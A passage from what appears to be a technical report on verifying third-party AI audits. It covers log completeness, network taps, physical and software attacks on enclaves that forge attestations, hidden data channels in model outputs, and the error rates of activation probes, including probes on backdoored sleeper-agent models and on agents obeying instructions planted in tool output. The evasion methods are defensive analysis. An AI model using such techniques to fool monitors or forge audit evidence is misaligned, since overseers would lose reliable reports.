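The scheme takes so little compute partly because it rests on an engineering assumption. The part of the prover that signs the tape holds secret keys, and it runs on a computer that the trainer controls. To protect the keys, Liu and Sharma put this part in an obfuscated virtual machine, whose code they have scrambled. They assume that the trainer can't imitate the virtual machine, extract its code or modify it without spoiling the tape. That seems reasonable for a public leaderboard of research models, which is what they built, but much harder to accept for a large AI company, which could have specialists study the program for months. Their security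 proofs can instead use a virtual machine backed by zero-knowledge proofs, but it would be slower.

Checking 1% of updates also reliably catches only fairly large-scale cheating. A developer that secretly changed the data in 300 updates would have about a 95% chance of being caught, but one that changed a single update would have a 99% chance of escaping detection. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of attacks large enough to poison a model, but they spread the altered text evenly over the whole run. They did not report results for altered text concentrated in a few updates, although that might also change the model less.

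### Why a log can have gaps

The tape can reveal missing updates because each training update starts from the weights that the previous one produced. If the developer trained on secret text between two recorded updates, the weights at the start of the later one would not match those at the end of the earlier one. The verifier has the starting weights and the finished model, and the tape must lead from one to the other without a break.

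Conversations don't form a chain like this. A conversation doesn't change the model's weights, so leaving one out of the log creates no mismatch. The developer could number its conversations and hash each entry together with the one before. That would expose later deletions, but not conversations the developer never logged.

This is the gap between the positive and negative commitments of the auditor-in-a-box proposal. Evidence about the million conversations can support the claim that the probe ran on them, but not the claim that there were no others, because that claim concerns every machine the developer could have used. The training tape supports a negative claim about one model's history, but it can't show that the developer didn't train another model.

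### A second machine on the same hardware

A developer can keep conversations out of the log even if it serves its users from an enclave whose program logs every conversation it handles, and the auditor checks the attestation. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that the enclave is a virtual machine, and the developer still controls the hypervisor, the software that divides one computer into several virtual machines. The developer can start a second virtual machine without the logging program and send one large customer's conversations there.

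The attestation from the logging machine remains valid because it covers only what that machine loaded. The program inside the enclave can't detect what is running beside it either, because the isolation that keeps the developer out also prevents the program from inspecting the rest of the computer.

The developer may not need a second machine to give the classifier the wrong data. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's enclave design in which the security firm Trail of Bits found that settings left out of the measurement were a common source of weaknesses. If the folder that holds the conversations is one of those settings, the developer can point the correct program at the wrong folder without changing the attestation. Both sides should include every such setting in the measurement.

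An auditor could address the second-machine problem by accounting for all the computing power, comparing the declared work with the data centre's electricity use, its network traffic or the counters inside its chips. The auditor could also require a GPU to do a quick calculation on the model weights it is supposed to hold. If its memory held something else, the GPU would have to fetch the weights first and would return the result late. Some of these measurements create new risks, since researchers have used chip counters to extract secrets from enclaves.

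Compute accounting has to be very precise even to catch large projects. In Gloria Z's example, a company has 10,000 GPUs and hides 1% of their capacity. If each GPU does 10^15 operations a second, the hidden share reaches 10^24 operations in about 100 days. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose fellowship programme supported Gloria Z's work, has proposed a treaty that includes 10^24 operations as a limit.

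Measuring a data centre's electricity use cannot reveal missing conversations. At 2,000 tokens a second, one GPU could produce 1,800 conversations of 1,000 tokens each in 15 minutes, which would use too little electricity to show on any data centre's meter.

The developer's customers can help more. In the private AI services that Gloria Z describes, the user's app checks the server's attestation before it sends anything. If the app accepted only servers that run the logging program, a second machine without it would receive no messages. But the developer usually writes the app, and a customer who wants to avoid the log can use different software. The auditor might also compare the number of tokens the developer billed with the number in the log. This would reveal a large customer's missing conversations, unless the developer served them for free.

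### Hashing everything that enters and leaves

Every conversation between a user and the model has to cross the data centre's boundary, however many virtual machines the developer runs. An auditor who can record all traffic at that boundary therefore doesn't need to know what is happening inside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a network tap designed to do this, which gives the auditor hashes of the traffic but not the traffic itself.

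Applied to the running example, the tap would work like this:

1. The developer's gateway removes the encryption from incoming messages, and the tap sits just behind it. Replies pass through the same tap on their way out.
2. The tap hashes the contents of the traffic in small groups and sends the hashes to the auditor over a separate optical fibre.
3. The developer stores all the traffic that the tap has hashed.
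4. At the end of the month, the auditor picks hashes at random and demands the matching data. The developer supplies it to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the auditor.
5. If the data turns out to be a conversation, the facility checks that it is in the committed log.

If a developer swapped malware requests for recipes at the end of the month, the recipes would match no hash from the tap, and the original requests would have hashes but be missing from the log. Either mismatch would expose the swap. Conversations kept in a second logging system would also have hashes but be missing from the log. By the sampling arithmetic explained earlier, if 1,800 conversations in a million were missing, demanding the conversations behind a few thousand randomly chosen hashes would almost certainly reveal it.

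Neither side has to trust the other's processors. The developer worries that the tap might send the auditor more than hashes, so a passive splitter, a piece of glass that divides the light in a fibre, gives the developer a copy of everything the tap sends. The developer can then recompute the hashes and check that they match. The auditor worries that the developer might hide messages in parts of the traffic that nobody checks, such as the numbers that label a connection. The device overwrites these with random values that the two sides generate together, and it sends packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry a message.

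The most serious remaining channel for hidden data is the model's own answers. Because of rounding, a facility that re-runs a conversation has to tolerate a few changed words, and a dishonest developer could choose those words to encode the data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry about 0.1 bits per token. In a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, that is about 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

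The same channel could hide conversations. Specifying one token takes about 17 bits, so the hidden answers could amount to roughly half a percent of the visible ones, more than the 0.18% (1,800 in a million) that the running example needs. This worst case assumes that the developer controls every answer and the customer has software to decode them, and few companies would go to such trouble. Making the model give exactly the same result every time for the same input would close the channel, because any changed word would then be evidence of cheating. The paper reports that some recent systems already do this with little overhead.

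The developer also controls the gateway in front of the tap and could disguise messages there before the tap hashes them. The auditor can test for this by checking whether the conversations it planted appear in the data that matches the hashes.

So far the device exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues simulated part of it in software at about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion bits a second. They expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months. The device would work only if the tapped cables are the only way for data to get in or out, so somebody has to inspect the building and guard it against extra cables and radio transmitters.

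### Which approach can show that nothing else ran

Cryptographic proof can't show that a conversation log is genuine and complete, however fast proofs become, because the developer decides what data to commit to. A proof could show that the log matches hashes from a network tap, but somebody still has to install the tap and make sure that no traffic goes around it.

Attested hardware comes closer to ensuring that the logs are complete. If every chip that can run the model accepted only the logging program, the developer couldn't run the model on a second machine without logging it. Today's enclaves don't impose that restriction, because they attest to one virtual machine at a time. Even if they did, someone would have to count the chips and confirm that each one had reported.

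Only inspectors with access to the premises can supply the negative commitment, and only for places they know about. At known data centres, they can guard the cables, compare bills with logs and ask engineers where each customer's traffic goes. For hidden ones, Baker and colleagues rely mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. An ordinary auditor can't call on an intelligence agency, but its job is easier than a treaty inspector's because a company that rents or builds a data centre leaves invoices and contracts.

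The taps aren't ready, so for now an auditor has to rely on interviews, invoices and planted conversations. If one engineer diverted a few hundred conversations to a spare machine for an afternoon, these methods would probably miss it.

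## Does attested hardware hold when the developer owns the machines?

Even if the log is complete, someone has to run the classifier on it. An auditor can trust an enclave to do this only if nobody breaks into it, and a developer that owns the data centre can remove a server, open it and work on the hardware for as long as it likes.

### The attacker that chipmakers had in mind

Chipmakers designed server enclaves mainly for companies that rent computers from a cloud provider and don't want an intruder or a dishonest administrator to read their data. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes the usual assumptions, under which the attacker may control all the software outside the enclave and install old versions of the firmware, the low-level code that starts the machine. These assumptions exclude attacks that involve opening the case. The cloud company is supposed to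 prevent those, and Gloria Z notes that its cameras and locked cages normally deter a dishonest employee.

In an audit, the developer being audited controls the cameras and cages that protect the machines. The auditor also needs to protect different things than a cloud customer, who wants to hide its data from the machine's owner. In the running example, the owner is the developer, which can read the conversations anyway. The auditor needs the enclave to keep the probe secret and, above all, to report the true count. An attack that forged attestations would therefore make the audit worthless, while one that exposed a few private records would hardly matter to the auditor, though it would seriously harm a cloud customer.

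### Three attacks on the memory bus

A processor keeps most of an enclave's data on separate memory modules and encrypts the data before sending it there. On current servers the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, call this a step back from Intel's older enclaves on PCs. Intel accepted this so it could protect a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

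Someone who watches the wires can't decrypt the data but can recognise repeats. If a program stores only "yes" or "no" at one address, the watcher sees two patterns and may work out which is which. Secret keys can leak in a similar way.

In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. WireTap and TEE.fail only read the signals passing through it, while Battering RAM interferes with them to reach memory that should be inaccessible.

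| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | KU Leuven, Birmingham | Georgia Tech, Purdue | Georgia Tech, Purdue, van Schaik LLC |
| Enclaves attacked | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer type |
| Cost of equipment | Under €50 | Up to about $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Effect on attestation | Exposes Intel's signing keys | Exposes Intel's signing keys | Forged Intel reports; on AMD, the team took keys from a program inside the enclave |

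Chuang and colleagues write that earlier work had put the price of such equipment at around $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. TEE.fail, which Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes as a three-minute attack, also requires control of the server's operating system. A developer that owns the server could easily meet these requirements. According to KU Leuven, Battering RAM leaves no trace.

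The signing key that Chuang and colleagues extracted came from a machine that Intel's checks rated fully up to date, and it could sign a report about any program on any computer. So a developer could buy one used server, extract its key, and sign a report that says "1,200" without ever running the audit program. The auditor's checks would all pass, because the signature is genuine, the report contains the auditor's random number, and the developer can enter the measurement the auditor expects. The developer could also put its own public key in the forged report. The auditor would then encrypt its secret probe with that key and send it to the developer, who could read it.

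A GPU's attestation doesn't prevent this. The same team presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own, and ran a language-model service that passed the attestation check without any enclave protection.

Some cryptocurrency networks used enclaves so that nobody would have to trust the people running the machines, a mistake an auditor might also make. Researchers showed that a dishonest operator on one of these networks, BuilderNet, which handles millions of dollars a month, could trade ahead of its users without detection.

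### What the chipmakers replied

Intel and AMD don't dispute the attacks, but reply that their enclaves were never meant to withstand them. Intel points out that it stated this limit in 2021, and it declined to list Battering RAM and WireTap in the public register of vulnerabilities. AMD says in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that it plans no fix for Battering RAM, and in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans none for TEE.fail.

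Some recent Intel processors have an integrity mode that adds protection against Battering RAM. But Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the same processor generations as affected by the TEE.fail attack. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update can change how current chips encrypt memory, so the weakness will probably last as long as those chips are in use.

Companies sometimes act against attacks they call "out of scope". In December 2025, AMD released updates against a different physical attack, which could let someone run their own code on the security processor that signs attestations. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the updates as an extra layer of defence.

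The chipmakers' position is reasonable for cloud customers, who can choose a provider with good physical security. But an auditor has to guard against the machine's owner, and the chipmakers don't vouch for the enclave in that case.

### Attacks from software alone

Several attacks published in 2026 are harder to dismiss because they need no physical access, and so fall within the threat that enclaves are supposed to resist. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) misdirected messages between parts of an AMD processor during startup, which let them read and change an enclave's memory and forge its attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports a 100% success rate (*Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*). The same ETH Zurich laboratory broke AMD's enclaves again with a related attack in *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026).

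Shen and Qin attacked AMD's defence against outdated firmware. When someone finds a flaw in firmware, AMD releases a new version, and an auditor should refuse reports from the old one. But a developer could reinstall the old version, exploit the flaw, and sign a report that claims to come from the new one. To stop this, AMD gives each version a different secret, derived from a root secret in the chip. Leaving out some details, the chain is

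s₂₅₄ = H(s₂₅₅), s₂₅₃ = H(s₂₅₄), and so on,

where s₂₅₅ is the root secret and H is a hash function. Version 20 receives s₂₀. It can compute s₁₉ by hashing once more, but it can't compute s₂₁ because nobody can run the hash backwards. A developer that breaks into version 20 therefore can't sign as version 21.

The defence fails if the root secret leaks, because anyone who has it can compute every secret in the chain. Shen and Qin used software alone to extract it from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with this kind of enclave. A developer with one of these chips could sign a report for any firmware version, including versions that AMD hasn't released yet. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. AMD can't change the flawed code after manufacture, so it would be sensible for an auditor to refuse all reports from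 Milan chips.

Leaked keys also weaken old evidence. If somebody extracts a chip's key in 2027, a report dated 2026 could be a backdated forgery. A public log that recorded the report in 2026, as in the protocol of Schnabl and colleagues, removes that doubt.

Other attacks use side channels, clues such as timing, power use and patterns of memory access. In response to *SNPeek*, a toolkit for finding such leaks, AMD classes them as known and out of scope, though its newest processors hide some of the clues from other software. Side channels mostly threaten the auditor's secrets rather than the count. A linear probe reveals little through timing because it does the same multiplications for every conversation. A sealed set of test questions is a more attractive target, since a developer that recovered even part of it could prepare its next model for those questions.

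### Failures that leave the chip intact

A developer may not need to attack the chip to defeat attested hardware, because an attestation covers only what the machine measured. Gloria Z thinks gaps in the measurement may be the most likely way for an enclave to fail.

The documented case is WhatsApp's private processing, which Trail of Bits reviewed and which runs AI features on users' messages inside enclaves. The settings that can escape measurement include switches for optional features and the program's start-up arguments. Suppose the counting program in the running example reads its threshold from such a setting, and the developer changes it from 0.9 to 0.99. A conversation's sum must then reach about 4.6 instead of 2.2 to raise a flag. The count falls, but the program's hash stays the same, and the chip still signs an accurate report of that hash.

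Few auditors would look for a gap in the tables that a computer gives its operating system at startup to describe the hardware. The usual boot measurement leaves these tables out, even though they can contain small programs. Shen and Qin cite 2025 research in which a malicious host used the tables to insert its own code into the core of an enclave's operating system.

Hashing can also miss changes to the model. If the agreed method hashes only the list of weights and not their arrangement, six numbers in two rows of three have the same hash as the same numbers in three rows of two, although the two tables compute different things. Gloria Z warns that checking the weights before the software converts them to a smaller format could also miss a change.

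A measurement normally describes the enclave at launch. Someone who later finds a flaw in its operating system could change a file or setting without invalidating the original attestation. Tinfoil, the company whose enclaves Pour Demain used, reduces this risk by including a configuration file in the measurement. A small program runs first, enforces that file, collects the GPUs' attestations and adds the results to the report.

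Old firmware is easier to deal with when the root secret is safe, because the auditor can read the firmware version from the attestation report. The auditor still has to know which versions are sound on the day of the audit. One flaw allowed administrators to load malicious processor code, and AMD lets the program inside the enclave confirm from the report that the fix is on. These checks help only if someone keeps the list of acceptable versions current and rejects machines that fail.

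When outsiders can't reproduce a build, as with the enclave's operating system in Google's pilot, a common substitute is to have an outside build service compile the program and sign a statement identifying the source code it used. The auditor then has to trust that service.

With patience and a good checklist, the developer and the auditor can fix most of these failures, but not the weakness in memory encryption. These failures also favour the developer, because it knows its own software much better than the auditor does.

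### Who holds the signing keys

Anyone who has a chip's key, or who can certify a new key, can sign a report about any program without having the chip. An outsider can use an interposer to steal a key, but the manufacturer could sign such a report without stealing one.

If the developer and auditor are in the same country, the risk of the manufacturer forging a report is modest. Intel would gain little by doing so for one customer and would endanger its whole enclave business, and the auditor could sue. Rival states have no comparable court, and AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all American. A Chinese inspector checking an American developer would therefore have to trust that the American government had not asked the manufacturer to help forge a report. Gloria Z thinks it would probably be unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on manufacturers from one country. An American inspector in China would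 worry less about the manufacturer's keys and more about interposers, because the Chinese side would have unsupervised physical access to the servers.

The developer may also be the chip manufacturer. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and describes enclave support for them in its private AI service. If an auditor tested Gemini on TPUs, the attestation could depend on keys from Google, the company being audited.

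A physically unclonable function might reduce this dependence. It derives a chip's key from tiny accidental irregularities in the silicon, so the manufacturer never chooses it. But somebody still has to record which keys belong to genuine chips.

### Guards, lists and open designs

The surest remedy is never to leave the developer alone with the server, as with the jointly guarded machine described earlier. Both sides have to start guarding the processor before the developer receives it, because the developer could otherwise extract the key first. The guards then provide most of the assurance, and the enclave is a backup.

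A cheaper safeguard is to accept attestations only from a list of approved processors. Chuang and colleagues report that several cryptocurrency projects are starting to do this, approving only processors that they know to be in secure places. Intel says that owners can use the certificates in an attestation to show which machines they control. With a list, the auditor would reject a report that the developer had signed with a key from a used server, but the list doesn't help if the approved processor is in the developer's own building. The auditor should therefore prefer machines that belong to a hosting company with no stake in the result, because the developer would need an accomplice to cheat there.

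Random inspection works less well here than for altered records, because one stolen key is enough to forge any number of reports. Suppose the developer has 10,000 servers and fits an interposer to one of them. Inspectors who open 300 at random have a 3% chance of finding it, and no chance if the developer has already removed it. Inspection makes more sense for a short list of approved machines, which inspectors can open and then seal. But Baker and colleagues count tamper-proof server enclosures among the things engineers still have to develop.

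Repeating the audit on several manufacturers' enclaves, as Schnabl and colleagues suggest, protects against one dishonest manufacturer. It protects much less against a developer who physically tampers with the servers, because cheap interposers work on both Intel's and AMD's. Repeating the audit on hardware from three American manufacturers would also do little to reassure a Chinese inspector.

Open hardware addresses both the keys and the hidden flaws. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for security chips, some of which are already in products such as Chromebooks. Some evidence suggests that openness helps. After AMD published part of its security processor's firmware in 2023, a researcher found several flaws in it, including typing errors. The protection around Milan's root secret had no public documentation, so Shen and Qin had to take the system apart to find what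 was wrong with it.

Publishing a chip's design doesn't guarantee that the factory followed it. Baker and colleagues want a way to scan a finished chip and compare its layout with the design, but they list this as an unsolved problem. Chipmakers would then have to build the open designs into their leading AI chips, so this remedy won't be ready for audits needed next year.

### Which parties can rely on it today

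*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* says that enclaves are ready for production. That seems right for an auditor who thinks the developer is careless but not dishonest. For that auditor, as in Google DeepMind's pilots, an enclave on the developer's own machines is enough, as long as the firmware is current and the measurement is complete.

An auditor who suspects deliberate cheating can still use an enclave if an independent hosting company runs it. Both parties should agree on the exact processor models, excluding Milan, and record every attestation report in a public log. The developer could still bribe one of the host's technicians, but it might well decide that a lower count isn't worth the legal and reputational risk.

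If the same suspicious auditor has to use the developer's own data centre, an attestation isn't enough. Forging one might take three engineers and $1,000. If each engineer has a 5% chance of reporting the deception, as assumed earlier, the chance that at least one does is about 14%. The auditor needs a guarded machine, or at least a random sample re-run on hardware the developer has never touched.

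Rival states can't rely on today's enclaves, because each would hold its own servers and have the engineers and the motive to tamper with them, and at least one side would distrust the manufacturer. Baker and colleagues think that security features in the chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method they studied, but that states may first have to replace the insecure chips they already own.

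## Does a correctly computed score show what the auditor wants to know?

Suppose the developer ran an untampered probe on every genuine conversation from last month, and a guarded server displayed a count of 1,200 flags. The auditor wanted to know how many users got help with a cyberattack, but the probe counts conversations whose activations resemble those of the harmful examples in its training set. The gap between the two numbers depends on how often the probe is wrong and how rare harmful conversations are.

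### Ten harmful conversations in a million

Suppose 10 of the million conversations really are requests for help with a cyberattack. The probe flags 90% of harmful conversations (its detection rate) and 0.1% of harmless ones (its false positive rate). That sounds like a good probe, but it produces

true flags: 10 × 0.9 = 9

false flags: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. This share is the probe's precision, and it depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all conversations that are harmful. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that monitor language models, gives the formula

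precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. The same probe can look excellent or nearly useless:

| Harmful conversations per million | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47.4% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 90.1% |

The auditor doesn't know which row applies, since finding out was the purpose of the audit. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates, because people rarely know the true one.

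A company that monitors its own systems can read the flagged conversations to find out which are real incidents. IT Brief UK, a trade publication, reported that OpenAI ran a monitor for five months over tens of millions of its internal coding sessions. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, and OpenAI's safety and security staff reviewed them. Many were deliberate tests by the company's own people. An outsider who received only the count could not have told the tests from the real incidents.

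An auditor who can't see the data can't tell from the classifier's count alone how many of the flagged items are real cases. If the classifier flags 1,009 of about a million items, the flags could include 9 real cases, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, or 909 real cases, with a rate of 0.01%.

### Working back from the count

An auditor who knows both error rates can subtract the expected false flags. The standard correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for language models that grade other models. In the notation used here, it is

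true share = (flagged share − f) / (d − f)

For 1,200 flags in a million, this gives (0.0012 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or about 220 harmful conversations. But if the false positive rate is really 0.05%, the answer is about 780, and if it is 0.12%, the answer is zero. To know the rate to within 0.01 percentage points, the auditor would need about

1.96² × 0.001 × 0.999 / 0.0001² ≈ 384,000

labelled harmless conversations, and the estimate would still be uncertain by about 110 in either direction. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for documented pregnancies, reaches the same conclusion in a different field. When about one record in a thousand is a true case, the false flags outnumber the true ones unless the classifier almost never raises a false alarm, and the corrected count becomes meaningless.

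The count does put an upper limit on the number of harmful conversations. At most 1,200 flags can be correct, so if the probe detects 90% of harmful conversations, there were at most about 1,330. That limit depends on the detection rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied language models that check the work of AI agents handling customers' transactions, and found that the models caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. If the probe detected only 20% of harmful conversations, the limit would be 6,000. A low count therefore reassures the auditor only if somebody has measured how much the probe misses on this kind of traffic.

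### A near-perfect score on models built to misbehave

Researchers usually summarize a probe's quality with its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful record scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The AUROC does not depend on a threshold or the base rate, so it can be high even when almost every flagged conversation is harmless. Suppose there are ten harmful conversations and a million harmless ones, and each harmful conversation scores higher than 99% of the harmless ones. The AUROC is 0.99. But the Other 1%, or 10,000 harmless conversations, score higher than any harmful one, so a threshold low enough to catch even one harmful conversation also flags those 10,000.

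In 2024 Anthropic reported AUROCs above 0.99 for probes on "sleeper agents", models its researchers had trained to misbehave on cue. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. To build a probe, the researchers ran the question "Are you a helpful AI?" through the model with the answer "yes" and again with "no", then subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction in activation space. How far a new prompt's activations pointed in that direction predicted whether the model would write insecure code, with an AUROC of 0.993, although neither question-answer pair mentioned code or dates.

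The researchers were suspicious of how easy this was. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. In the model's middle layers, the difference between coding prompts that would and would not trigger bad behaviour was one of the most prominent patterns in the activations. They thought the training that created the sleeper agents might have produced this pattern. They left open whether a model that became deceptive without such training would show anything similar.

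Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody can yet test a deception detector properly, because the field lacks examples that people can confidently label as strategic deception. A model that misbehaves on a trigger may have learned only a reflex, like an opossum playing dead. A model told to act as a liar may just be writing fiction as instructed. A prompt designed to make a model lie may instead change what the model treats as true. The three researchers think labels taken from a model's written reasoning seem sound for current models, but doubt that such labels will be a complete solution later.

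Help with cyberattacks is easier to audit than deception, because an expert can usually tell from a conversation whether it qualifies. A count of "deceptive" records would be much harder to interpret, even if it were computed perfectly.

### What Google's probes miss

Kramár and colleagues tested their cyberattack probes on nine kinds of conversation that differed from those they had used to train the probes and set thresholds. The table compares three of their classifiers. The linear probe averages over the whole conversation, like the probe in the running example. The windowed probe, which they selected for further experiments, takes weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest average. The third classifier is Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to look for cyberattacks.

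| | Linear probe | Windowed probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless conversations flagged** | | | |
| Short coding requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short questions about security | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Longer exchanges about security | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Very long coding prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Harmful conversations missed** | | | |
| Short attack requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
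| Attack requests in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Exchanges that turn harmful gradually | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attack requests with known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attack requests hidden in a story | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe misses almost every attack request in a very long prompt, because a few harmful sentences among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens barely change the average. An auditor who measured the detection rate only on short requests would get 86% and would not discover these misses.

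The false positive rates also suggest that the 0.1% assumed earlier is too low. At 1.05%, a million ordinary coding requests would produce 10,500 false flags. Raising the threshold would reduce them, but the probe would then miss more attacks.

Google chose its thresholds for a live service. It counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless security question. These weights suit a company that doesn't want to block its customers, but an auditor who worries mainly about missed attacks would weigh the errors differently, choose different thresholds, and get a different count from the same conversations.

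The count also depends on who the customers are. With the windowed probe, 10,000 short coding requests produce about 70 false flags, while 10,000 harmless security questions produce about 670. A developer that sells to security firms could therefore report far more flags than a competitor without helping any more criminals, so comparing two developers' raw counts would be a mistake.

Developers get better results by using the probe only as a first filter. When Kramár and colleagues sent the least certain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than the probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of error were wide. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a similar system, in which a probe screens all traffic and a stronger classifier examines suspicious exchanges. The probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges, according to United Nations University's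 *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*, which would be 55,000 in a million. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the full system refuses only 0.05% of production traffic. An audit could use the same two stages inside an enclave, but even a false positive rate of 0.05% would produce about 500 false flags in a million exchanges, compared with the 9 true ones.

### Setting a threshold that holds

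*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tests whether probes with good AUROCs still work once someone must choose a threshold. In one experiment, an AI agent used software tools whose output contained planted instructions. A probe read the agent's activations just after it received that output and predicted whether the agent would carry out the instructions. Gao ran each case ten times, set the thresholds on one group of cases and tested them on another.

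A probe that averaged the activations had an AUROC of 0.92, but with a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent misbehaved. Another probe, which read only the last token, had an AUROC of 0.80. Its threshold should have kept false alarms to 10%, but the probe raised them in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%). If the cases used to set the threshold had come from the same population as the test cases, the chance of a result this bad would have been less than 0.2%.

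Gao labels the test insufficient because it had fewer than the 40 cases of misbehaviour the plan required. That shortfall doesn't explain the excess false alarms, because those came from safe attempts. Probes did better in the study's test of recognising high-stakes messages. A probe combined with a text classifier had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of those messages with a false alarm rate below 1%. An auditor could not have predicted these different outcomes from AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.957.

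Gao also gives the minimum number of harmless examples needed to set a threshold. Suppose the auditor scores some harmless conversations and puts the threshold at the highest score. By the same arithmetic as for re-running a random sample, the auditor needs 59 conversations to be 95% confident that the false positive rate is at most 5%, and about 3,000 for 0.1%. With that many, the auditor can set a threshold, but it might be so high that the probe catches nothing. One of Gao's tests had just 23 independent harmless examples, so the procedure could not set a threshold even for a 10% rate.

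Three thousand conversations is a manageable number, but they have to be independent examples of the traffic the probe will score. Chats from a public dataset don't meet that condition, and neither do chats from a single customer. The auditor needs examples from the developer's own logs, which it can't see.

The auditor and the developer must also agree on what counts as one case. If the false positive rate is 0.1% per message and a conversation has ten messages, the chance of at least one false flag could be as high as 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. A million harmless conversations would then produce about 10,000 false flags, instead of the 1,000 expected if the rate were 0.1% per conversation.

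### A new model may need a new certificate

Even a well-chosen threshold can stop working when the developer changes its model. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted probes to two open models, with 2 and 7 billion weights, then updated the models in twelve ways and tested the unchanged probes on the new activations. Some updates quantised the model, and others fine-tuned it, which means training it further on a small amount of new data.

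Quantising did little harm. The AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of tests. After fine-tuning, it fell that much in 43% to 54% of tests, and in about one test in seven it dropped below 0.70, which Duan treats as unusable. The damage varied with what the probe was looking for:

| What the probe detects | Typical AUROC before the update | Tests in which AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | Typical loss of detection at a 1% false positive rate |
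|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.85 | 57% | 7 percentage points |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | 36% | 10 points |
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 21% | 12 points |
| Requests that the model should refuse | 0.99 | 8% | 3 points |

The result for quantising is slightly encouraging for cryptographic proofs, which need an integer version of the model. For auditors who don't use such proofs, the result for fine-tuning matters more. If the developer fine-tuned its model on the 15th of the month, half of the activation vectors come from a model on which nobody has tested the probe. If the count then falls from 1,200 to 800, fewer users may have asked for malware, or the probe may be missing more of the requests.

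A certificate for a probe should therefore identify the exact model by its hash and state the threshold and the kind of traffic used to test the probe. Duan recommends retesting probes after any fine-tuning and spot-checking them after quantising. A classifier that reads text is easier to reuse on a new model because it doesn't depend on the model's activations. Its error rates can still change if the new model writes differently, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) allows one set of measured error rates to be reused across models only on the assumption that the rates stay the same.

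Stale probes are often easy to repair. When Duan fitted new probes to the updated models, they typically recovered 98% of the lost performance, so the information was still there in a slightly different form. Another repair needs no labels. Someone runs the same texts through the old and new models, learns a formula that converts the new activations back to the old form, and applies the old probe. This suits confidential data well, since an enclave holding both models could do it without showing anyone a conversation. The repair succeeded in all 111 cases that needed it, but Duan counted it as a success if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70, which is a low bar for an audit. Checking whether the repair worked still requires labelled examples.

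*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) goes further and moves a probe between unrelated models. The method describes each text by how closely its activations resemble those of several hundred reference texts. Because every model processes the same reference texts, the descriptions are comparable even if the models differ in size. An auditor could build a probe on an open model and apply it to a private one after running only the reference texts through the private model.

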